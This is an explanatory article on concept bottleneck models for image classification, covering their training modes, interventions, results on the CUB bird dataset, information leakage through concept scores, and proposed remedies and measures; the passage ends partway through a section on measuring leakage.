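# Concept bottleneck models: how far their explanations can be trusted, and what pretrained image backbones do to them

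## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it promise to explain?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores its input on a list of concepts that people named in advance, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. An ordinary image classifier predicts the class directly from pixels, and anyone who wants to know why it chose that class has to analyse the network afterwards. With a CBM, they can read the scores, overwrite one that looks wrong, and check whether the predicted class changes.

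Researchers built recognisers of this kind for faces and animals around 2009, but neural networks without a concept layer soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived and named the design, and showed that it could come close to ordinary networks in accuracy. Its motivating example is a radiologist who grades arthritis in knee X-rays and wants to know whether the model would still predict "severe" if it had not detected a bone spur. The University of Cambridge course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents almost all concept-based interpretable architectures as versions of the CBM.

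### From image to scores to class

A CBM computes x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ), where x is the image. The concept predictor g turns the image into k scores ĉ, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns those scores into a predicted class ŷ. Without hats, c and y stand for the true concepts and the true class in the training data. Concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches c, and task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches y. A CBM requires concept labels for the images only during training.

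A toy model has three concepts and two species. For one photograph, the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for red wing, 0.2 for curved beak and 0.7 for spotted breast. The label predictor is linear, so for each species it multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products. Species A has the weights 2, −1 and 1, and species B has −1, 3 and 1.

| | Red wing | Curved beak | Spotted breast | Total |
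|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, predicted scores | 2 × 0.9 | −1 × 0.2 | 1 × 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Species B, predicted scores | −1 × 0.9 | 3 × 0.2 | 1 × 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Species A, curved beak set to 1 | 2 × 0.9 | −1 × 1 | 1 × 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Species B, curved beak set to 1 | −1 × 0.9 | 3 × 1 | 1 × 0.7 | 2.8 |

The model predicts A by 2.3 to 0.4, largely because red wing contributes 1.8 of A's points. A birder looks at the photograph and sees that the beak is plainly curved. She sets the curved-beak score to 1 and runs the label predictor again, and B wins by 2.8 to 1.5. Replacing a predicted concept score with a person's value and predicting again is called an intervention. Interventions are what most set CBMs apart from methods that explain a finished network.

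An intervention changes a number inside the model, and its effect on the prediction doesn't show what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted grade, because the score is a useful predictor.

Scores like 0.9 and 0.2 are called soft, and rounding them to present or absent makes them hard. Some CBMs instead pass the label predictor a logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function would convert into a probability between 0 and 1. This difference mattered for interventions in the bird experiments described below.

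### Three ways to train one

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the model's two functions. The concept loss, C, is the total mismatch between predicted and true concepts over the training images, and the task loss, T, is the total mismatch between predicted and true classes over the same images.

- Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor minimises Σ C(g(x), c), and the label predictor minimises Σ T(f(c), y), so f learns from the true concepts.
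- Sequential training fits g in the same way and holds it fixed. It then fits f on the outputs of g by minimising Σ T(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [T(f(g(x)), y) + λ·C(g(x), c)].

The weight λ sets how much the concepts count in joint training, which approaches ordinary training without the concepts as λ approaches zero and sequential training as λ grows without limit.

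An independently trained label predictor f learns from true concept values, which are zeros and ones, but at test time it receives g's imperfect predictions. Sequential training removes this mismatch because f adapts to the errors g makes. Joint training also lets the task loss reshape the concept scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that joint training often gives the best classification, at the risk that concepts drift from their intended meanings. The resulting problem is called leakage, meaning that a concept's score carries information about the class or other concepts beyond what the concept's true value carries. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the independent CBM as its minimal-leakage baseline because that model's label predictor learned from true concepts.

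### The backbone under the concept predictor

Most people build g by adding a layer to a backbone, an image network that turns pixels into a list of features. The added layer turns those features into concept scores. The backbone is usually pretrained, most often on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

Small datasets make it almost unavoidable to start from a pretrained backbone. *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification* (2015) compared two networks, both now old, on the main bird benchmark. The network trained from scratch reached a mean accuracy of 11.4%, while the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 58.0%.

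A pretrained backbone can be frozen, so that training changes only the new layers on top, or fine-tuned, so that training also adjusts the backbone's weights. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) compares the two, calling them fixed-feature and full-network transfer. Freezing takes little compute and can work very well. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports 98.1% accuracy on a small demonstration task from a frozen ImageNet network and one new linear layer fitted on 30 images. It cautions that ImageNet already contained pictures of the target classes. The same caveat applies to birds, which make up 59 ImageNet classes by the count in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018). An ImageNet backbone therefore has features for telling some kinds of bird apart before any training on concept labels.

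The receptive field of a feature is the area of the image that can influence it. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that this area covers most or all of the photograph in the networks most CBMs use. The architecture therefore allows a "curved beak" score to depend on the tail or the branch. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows, however, that influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve, so the effective receptive field is much smaller than the theoretical one.

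A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit on frozen features or scores to find out what information they contain. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because measuring with a probe does not change the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) stress this limit in their survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

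### The birds

Nearly all the evidence about visual CBMs involves one dataset, CUB-200-2011 (CUB). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr and filtered by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, with five workers to an image, and answered questions in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The answers make 312 yes-or-no attributes per image. CUB suits CBMs because it provides classes, concepts, and the locations of the parts that the concepts describe.

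The attribute labels are noisy because a single worker, not a birding expert, supplied them for each image, and different workers might call the same belly "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts. Most later work on CBMs starts from this processed version.

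CUB has two kinds of concept label. Image-level labels record what one worker reported for one photograph. Class-level labels come from the vote and are identical for every image of a species, even one in which the wing is hidden. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that the vote is an approximation, with exceptions for hidden parts and for differences between the sexes and between young and adult birds. Saralajew and colleagues find that the two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

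Caltech warns on CUB's official page that the dataset also shares images with ImageNet, so pretraining on ImageNet may expose a backbone to some of CUB's test photographs.

### What Koh and colleagues found in 2020

The 2020 experiments used images of birds and knees. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-ray observations from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running clinical study. The target was a four-level grade of arthritis severity, and the concepts were ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space at specific locations. Unlike the bird concepts, the knee concepts were labeled separately for each image, so two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

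Both concept predictors started from ImageNet weights. The knee predictor was a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network) with its last 12 convolutional layers fine-tuned. The bird predictor was a larger network, Inception-v3, with all layers fine-tuned. The label predictor was a single linear layer for the birds, as in the toy example, and a small three-layer network for the knees. The control was a standard model with the same architecture but no concept loss, and its concept errors came from a linear probe. Knee errors are root mean square errors (RMSE) on grades from 0 to 3.

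| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard model. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models had error rates about 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the standard model. Joint training recovered most of that loss, as one would expect, because it lets the concept predictions shift to suit the final task. The bird concept error of about 3% is measured against class-level labels, so a model can keep it low by recognising the species.

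CUB accuracies also vary a good deal between papers, so small differences deserve little weight. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 69.9% for a sequential CBM and 70.4% for an independent one, while the errors above correspond to roughly 76%. Saralajew and colleagues get 72.6% from a joint CBM on a ResNet-18 with class-level labels.

In the 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by having a program, rather than a radiologist or birder, replace predicted concepts with their recorded true values. In the knee task, correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the program corrected concepts in groups, because someone who looks at a wing and reports its colour settles every wing-colour concept at once. It picked the groups in random order, and accuracy rose substantially, but only after it had corrected several groups.

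Independent models gained the most on both tasks, which makes sense because their label predictor was trained on the kind of value that an intervention supplies. The joint bird model, the most accurate CBM on birds, did not improve. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the model passing logits to its label predictor. A person marks a concept as present with a 1, but logits have no natural value for "present", so the researchers had to substitute an extreme value from the training data. When they retrained the joint model to pass probabilities instead, interventions worked, but the species error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

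The knee experiments showed a similar problem. When λ was 0.01 instead of 1, joint training produced a model whose error rose slightly when the program replaced its predicted concepts with the true values. A linear label predictor also benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one with similar accuracy, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that task and concept accuracy are not enough to predict how well interventions will work.

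Later results in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) are consistent with this. The accuracy of joint CBMs with soft scores dips partway through a sequence of random corrections, so a user who fixes some concepts and stops can end up with lower accuracy than before. All these simulations are also optimistic, because they assume that the person never misjudges a concept, and the bird experiments assume that every bird of a species has the same concepts.

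In the last experiment of the 2020 paper, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, one type per species, then reshuffled the pairing for the test. The standard model misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the CBMs in 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that many species share a concept, so in training each concept appears against many backgrounds and the background predicts it less well. The advantage is real but partial. The concept error was about 7%, double the figure for ordinary photographs. Pasted images may simply be harder, but the error would also rise if the concept scores depended partly on the background.

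### Concept embedding models

A plain CBM passes only one number per concept to its label predictor. If the list of concepts omits whatever separates two species, accuracy suffers. One remedy is to add unlabelled neurons next to the concept scores and let the label predictor use both. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested such hybrids in *Concept Embedding Models* and found them accurate, but intervening to correct a concept had little effect on the predicted label because the class information passed through the extra neurons.

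Their own proposal, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a learned vector instead of a single number. For each concept, two small layers turn the backbone's features into a vector v⁺, which represents the concept as present, and a vector v⁻, which represents it as absent. A scoring function shared across concepts takes both vectors and outputs a probability p that the concept is present. The model then combines the vectors as p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻, concatenates the results for all concepts, and passes them to a linear label predictor. Training is joint, with a weight on the concept loss that plays the same role as λ.

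The user sees each concept's probability p. An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixture with v⁺ or v⁻ alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the label predictor for interventions by making random ones during training, when each concept's p has a 0.25 probability of being replaced by the true value.

In the researchers' tests on CUB, a celebrity-face dataset and three synthetic tasks, these models matched or beat networks without concepts and responded to corrections far better than the hybrids did. In one test on CUB, the researchers trained on a random quarter of the concepts and used the learned vectors to predict the rest. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid. Saralajew and colleagues later found the same advantage in task accuracy over plain CBMs, measuring 76.9% for a concept embedding model and 72.6% for their joint CBM.

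However, the extra capacity also gives the label predictor information that the user doesn't see. The quarter-of-CUB model had 28 concepts with vectors of length 16, so its label predictor received 448 numbers while a user would see 28. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also noticed that the vectors for "white wings" cluster by species and that the models tolerate a few wrong corrections, and they suggest that even the "incorrect" vector carries useful information about the class. This helps accuracy, but it means that a displayed probability may be a small part of what its concept contributes to the prediction.

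### When the scores explain the prediction

Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two ways a CBM's explanation can fail, each corresponding to a condition that a good explanation must meet.

One condition is that the model predicts the class only from what the concept scores mean. In the toy example, the 0.2 for curved beak should matter only as an estimate of how likely a curved beak is. The condition fails if the label predictor also uses vectors or neurons that the user never sees (a bypass), or if the exact score, 0.2 rather than 0.3, encodes other information about the species (leakage).

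The other condition, called grounding, is that each score is based on the evidence a person would look for in the image to judge that concept. A model can violate grounding without any bypass, for example by computing "curved beak" from plumage typical of curve-beaked species. Its concept accuracy may still be excellent.

Poor grounding also damages interventions. Suppose the curved-beak score had tracked the overall look of species B during training. The weight of 3 on this score for species B would then reflect "looks like species B" and have little to do with beaks. When the birder sets the score to 1, she means only that the beak is curved, but the label predictor responds as if the whole bird looked like species B.

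## How can concept scores carry hidden information about the class?

A concept score can be right about its concept and still reveal the class. Suppose two species, P and Q, both have red wings in every photograph, so wing colour cannot distinguish them. But the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for red wing on photographs of P and 0.7 on photographs of Q. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect, yet a label predictor can learn to separate the species with a threshold at 0.8. A user who reads "red wing: 0.7" will think the model is slightly unsure about the wing, when the label predictor is using the score to identify Q.

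Rounding destroys this signal because both scores become 1, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish P from Q. An intervention destroys it too. Suppose a birder correctly confirms the red wing on a photograph of Q by changing the score from 0.7 to 1. The new score is on P's side of the threshold, so the model changes its prediction from Q, the right species, to P.

Several scores can also encode the class together when no single score does. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The concept predictor could score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, as in these invented numbers:

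| Image | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Cat 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Dog 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Dog 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The difference between the fur and tail scores separates the animals, although no threshold on either score alone does. Eight yes-or-no signals are enough to distinguish 200 species, and a CBM on CUB has 112 scores in which such signals could be hidden.

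### Why training produces such scores

Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, and in the red-wing example a leak lowers this total unless λ is above about 5. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a score of p for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln p, which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for a score of 0.7. Lowering Q's score from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore adds about 0.13 to the concept loss, averaged over the two species. The same change reduces the task loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally common classes, to almost nothing.

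A larger λ may shrink the leak without removing it. Scores of 0.90 and 0.89 would add less than a twentieth as much to the concept loss, and the label predictor can make up for the narrower gap with larger weights.

Concept scores often carry hidden information about the class even in sequential training, where the concept predictor is fitted without class labels. This happens because a soft score also reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and that distance can vary with the class. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a simple example from four clusters of points in a plane. The concept is present in the upper two clusters, and the class alternates from each cluster to the next one up.

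| Height of cluster | Concept | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | present | 1 |
| 1 | present | 0 |
| −1 | absent | 1 |
| −2 | absent | 0 |

Whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class, since each class supplies one of the two clusters on either side. But the soft score rises with height, so each of the four clusters gets a different range of scores. A label predictor that looked up the most similar scores in the training data was right 85.6% of the time. When the scores were rounded, its accuracy fell to 49.5%.

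Independent training leaves the same extra information in the scores, but its label predictor has had no chance to learn that 0.7 means Q.

### Digits without fours or fives

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed early on that leakage can occur without joint training. Their models classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image. A label predictor that used the concepts' true values would therefore be right half the time, but the sequential model reached 69% accuracy.

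The "is a 4" score should be low for all the remaining digits, but it is lower for some than for others. The score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and a model given only each image's position along that direction could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. When Lockhart and colleagues ran a version of the test, accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded scores.

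Mahinpei and colleagues then used concepts with no meaning. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as which side of a plane an image fell on. The task was again to classify digits as odd or even, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
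| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99%. The hard column matters too, because a hundred meaningless yes-or-no answers still roughly describe the image. This isn't strictly leakage, since the true values of the concepts carry the information. But in both columns the label predictor does well from concepts that explain nothing, so high task accuracy is poor evidence that a model's concepts matter to the class.

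A third experiment left out a concept that the task needs. Each data point had three independent random numbers, and its class was whether at least two of them were positive. The concepts were the signs of the numbers, but the model had labels for only two. Those two signs agree half the time, and then they determine the class. Otherwise the class depends on the third sign and can only be guessed, so true concept values allow 75% accuracy. The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1.

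It did this by putting the missing third number into the other two scores. Each of those scores predicted the third number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and 0.5 means no information. Even when all three concepts were labelled, each score still predicted the other two concepts with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the three concepts are independent in the data.

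Two natural remedies failed. One was to add an unlabelled neuron to represent the missing concept. Across repeated runs, this neuron predicted the concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, which means that it learned the concept in some runs but not in others. The other was concept whitening, which aligns directions inside a network with concepts and removes the correlations between them. Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, and each direction here had a map of activations rather than one number. A small network could identify any of three concepts about digits from any one direction with over 95% accuracy.

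The whitened model also shows how leakage can distort an explanation. The task was designed so that two of the concepts mattered equally, but the model's final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056. A user comparing the weights would have concluded that one concept hardly matters.

### Sufficient but never minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces these results to the training objective. In the statistical terms it uses, a representation of a concept is sufficient if it contains all the information about the concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss pushes each score towards sufficiency, because a score that lacks information about its concept predicts the concept badly. But no term in the standard loss pushes towards minimality. Even a score that encoded the whole photograph would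 satisfy the concept loss if the concept could still be read from it.

Let Z be the score, C the concept's true value, X the image, and I mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Standard training raises I(Z; C). A real bottleneck would also need I(Z; X | C) to be zero, so that once someone knows whether the wing is red, the score reveals nothing more about the image. If two red-winged birds get red-wing scores of 0.9 and 0.7, both scores indicate a red wing, but the difference between them carries further information about the images, so I(Z; X | C) is not zero.

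Their clearest evidence comes from MPI3D, a synthetic dataset in which every property of every image is known. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour, its size and the camera height. Those concepts carry little information about shape, and a model that passed on only hard concept values was right 24.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary CBM, trained jointly on the same concepts.

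The CBM's scores also contained information about the object's vertical position, which was unrelated to the shape and was not one of the concepts. A task loss does not reward keeping such information. It remains because nothing removes it, which fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that leakage doesn't depend on joint training.

### Rounding, sampling and side channels

The obvious remedy is to pass only hard concepts, meaning yes-or-no values, to the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues keep independent training but change the prediction step. If red wing scores 0.9, they draw 200 random sets of yes-or-no values in which red wing is present about 90% of the time, classify each set, and average the results. The score can still shift the average, but only as a probability that the concept is present.

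Hard models lose accuracy for two reasons, and the researchers propose a fix for each. The first is that ordinary concept predictors score each concept separately. Suppose a wing is either red or blue, and the predictor gives each colour a probability of one half. Drawing the two values separately will make the wing both red and blue a quarter of the time, and neither colour another quarter. An autoregressive predictor avoids this by predicting concepts in sequence, basing each prediction on the image and the values already drawn. Once it has drawn "red", it can give "blue" a probability near zero.

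Their results on CUB are below. Concept accuracy here counts a prediction as correct only if all 112 concepts are right, which is a much stricter measure than average accuracy per concept.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
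| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

At λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never predicts every concept correctly, yet it predicts the species about as accurately as any model in the table. Havasi and colleagues conclude that its concept scores must encode information about the species in some other form. The interventions support this conclusion, because sequential and joint soft models still misclassified birds after the program had supplied every true concept. The corrections had removed the leaked information.

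The comparison between soft and hard models is less controlled than the researchers suggest. The soft independent model and the hard model fit their concept predictors with the same loss, so leakage cannot explain the 20-point gap between them in concept accuracy. A likelier cause is that the hard model trained for 150 epochs (passes through the data) and the soft one for 60. The hard models also had a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones had a linear layer. The table does support the claim that an autoregressive hard model can come within a point of the best soft model at predicting species.

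On CUB, the autoregressive model took 200 epochs of 83 seconds each to train, roughly five times the total training time of a soft model. Interventions are also more complicated, because correcting a late concept in the sequence should change the earlier ones, and the model has to reweight its samples to do this.

The second reason is that the concept list may omit something the class depends on. To address this, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of 100 extra yes-or-no values that the model learns without labels. This is a bypass that can be switched off. The model uses the side channel when accuracy matters most. If the user instead needs a prediction that the named concepts fully account for, a small extra network estimates which side-channel values are likely given those concepts, and the model averages its predictions over them.

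When only some of CUB's concept groups were available in training, the side channel made the hard model as accurate as the leaky joint model. Interventions still worked, but less well when the model had only one or two groups. The 100 extra values still have no names for the user to read.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty. If a branch hides half the wing, 0.5 is a better score than 0 or 1. Lockhart and colleagues tried to preserve this uncertainty while preventing leakage by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off. They round the result of each run and then average them, so a concept gets an intermediate score only if the runs disagree.

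On the four clusters above, accuracy stayed at 49.7%, so the leak was gone. On a dataset where one class consists entirely of points whose concept can't be determined, averaging raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. The true concept values carry no information about the class in that dataset either, so the gain counts as leakage under the definition used here, even though the score reflects real uncertainty about the concept. Whether it should count depends partly on what we want users to be able to infer from a score.

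An easier response is to change the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concept list needs revising. In their example, "apple" and "grapefruit" don't predict which fruit sells, because buyers want small apples and acidic grapefruit. If "small apple" and "acidic grapefruit" replace them, the new concepts predict sales perfectly, and the model doesn't need leaked information. This works only if somebody knows which concepts are missing and can label them.

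### Penalising everything but the concept

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing requirement to the loss. Their minimal CBM gives each concept a fixed target, +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalizes the squared distance between the model's score (here a logit) and the target, with a weight γ. In the red-wing example, photographs of P and Q have the same target, so any gap between their scores incurs a penalty. The model also adds random noise to each score in training, which makes a small gap hard for the label predictor to use.

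To test the penalty, the researchers left some known properties off the concept list and estimated how much information about them the scores still contained. The table gives that estimate as a share of the initial uncertainty. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shapes3D is another synthetic dataset, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | With strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary CBM | With strongest penalty |
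|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty works completely on the synthetic images but only slightly on photographs. On CUB, the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that full removal is still difficult on varied data. They regard the drop in task accuracy as a sign of success, since the model has stopped using information it was not supposed to have. Average concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, models with the weaker penalties responded best to interventions that corrected only some of the concepts.

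Even a perfect penalty of this kind would not ensure grounding, because it depends only on how each score compares with the recorded label, not on where the evidence for the score came from. With class-level labels, a network that inferred every concept from the species would incur no penalty.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Its author, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, also led the work on concept embedding models, which leak a good deal. He begins by observing that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept that a task will need. The image then contains information about the class that the listed concepts would not supply even if they were known perfectly.

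A model without leakage cannot use information missing from its concept list, so the list limits its accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB from 112 concepts to 22, an independent CBM identified the species in 47.6% of photographs. Few people would deploy such a model if a more accurate one were available. An accurate model needs the missing information, and he concludes that the useful question is how to control leakage.

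He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation can be split into the part that an intervention overwrites and a residual part. R denotes all the residuals together, and Y denotes the class.

- Sufficiency requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residuals hold everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts.
- Localisation requires the overwritten part to add as much about the class as the true concept would, so that changing it has the effect a person intends.

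Sufficiency is easy to train for by adding a task loss to the objective, computed by predicting the class from the residuals and the true values of all concepts. The lowest loss a label predictor could reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the class that remains once the concepts and residuals are known, which equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data fix the first term, so the only way to lower this minimum is to put more information about the class into the residuals, beyond what the concepts provide.

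Localisation has no such derivation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to occur because networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions, and reading a concept from the place where interventions put it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

He tested the idea on an extreme case, a hybrid model in which 500 unlabelled neurons bypass the 22 concept scores. With the added loss, the hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy on the reduced version of CUB. Its concept AUC was 93.7%, against 93.9% for the independent CBM, and its accuracy rose as the program corrected concepts. The label predictors of the two models also relied on similar concepts. For a typical species, they shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights, while two independent CBMs with different random starts shared 4.5. Without the added loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

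### How well the defence answers the critics

Leakage does not always ruin interventions, as one criticism claims it does. Besides the hybrid, Espinosa Zarlenga shows that concept embedding models and several others still respond well with only 22 concepts. The result also explains why earlier findings conflicted. The hybrids that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested in 2022 hardly responded to corrections, while Havasi and colleagues' side-channel models did respond. Havasi and colleagues had trained their label predictor on true concepts together with the side channel, which is almost the same as using the added loss.

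Leakage can still cause the harm critics describe. Large hybrids, joint models that pass on logits, and concept embedding models trained without random interventions all stopped improving under the program's corrections when they had 22 concepts and no added loss. With all 112 concepts, the corrections did improve them, though less than they improved the independent CBM.

The defence also requires a model that can keep the leaked information after an intervention. A concept embedding model can keep it in its vectors. In a plain CBM, a birder who overwrites a score erases any other information it carried. On a version of AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, the added loss made plain joint CBMs more accurate than independent ones, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy. The defence does not apply to the model that scores red wing 0.9 for P and 0.7 for Q.

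Critics also say that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that they rarely define "interpretable", and that his hybrid does as well as the independent CBM or better by the usual measures (concept accuracy, response to interventions, label-predictor weights). But these measures mostly fail to detect leakage. The red-wing scores, for example, have perfect concept accuracy despite leaking. Similar top-five weights show that the hybrid uses the named concepts in a familiar way, but not how much the other 500 neurons contribute. On the reduced CUB task, the hybrid's accuracy is about 26 percentage points higher than that of a model limited to the same concepts, and the displayed scores cannot explain the difference.

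His claim that leak-free models cannot fully explain their predictions either, if the concept list is incomplete, seems wrong, or at least confuses explaining a model's predictions with explaining the bird's true species. An independent CBM with 22 concepts gets the species wrong more than half the time, but its 22 scores determine every prediction, including the mistakes. The hybrid is right more often, but a user who sees only its scores cannot reconstruct why. Which model is preferable depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday photographs would choose the hybrid, while a radiologist who has to justify a diagnosis might not.

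One of his own experiments should make users cautious about taking a good response to interventions as evidence that a model's concept scores are reliable. He trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The network then responded well to interventions on those neurons, even though the neurons' own outputs matched the concepts with an AUC of only 81%, compared with about 94% for the models trained on concepts.

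Leaked information may include shortcuts that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this safety concern is legitimate, but he considers it a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer it. That is a fair point, but people often choose a CBM because they hope to catch such shortcuts by reading the concepts, and a shortcut that runs through 500 unnamed neurons won't appear in the concept scores.

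Both camps support a separate channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Havasi and colleagues built one, Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires one, and Almudévar and colleagues propose adding one to their minimal CBM in future work. The channel keeps the class signal out of the red-wing score, where a user would mistake it for information about the wing. Users can also compare the model's prediction with the channel to its prediction with the channel's contents averaged out, which they cannot do with a plain leaky score. If the predicted species changes, the named concepts were not enough to produce the original answer.

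## How is leakage measured, and what do the measures miss?

Leakage is surplus information, and researchers measure information with entropy. The entropy of the class, H(Y), measures how uncertain someone is about the species before seeing any score. If a photograph shows species P or species Q with equal probability, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For 200 equally common species, it is about 7.6 bits, since identifying one takes seven or eight yes-or-no questions. The general formula is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of class y.

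Mutual information, I(Z; Y), is the amount by which uncertainty about the class Y, written H(Y), falls when someone learns a second quantity, Z. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Z. It is zero if Z and Y are independent, and it cannot exceed H(Y).

### Counting the surplus

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) built two leakage scores from these quantities. Concept-task leakage is the information a concept's score carries about the class beyond what the concept's true value carries:

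I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)

The subtraction is needed because a concept is supposed to be informative about the class.

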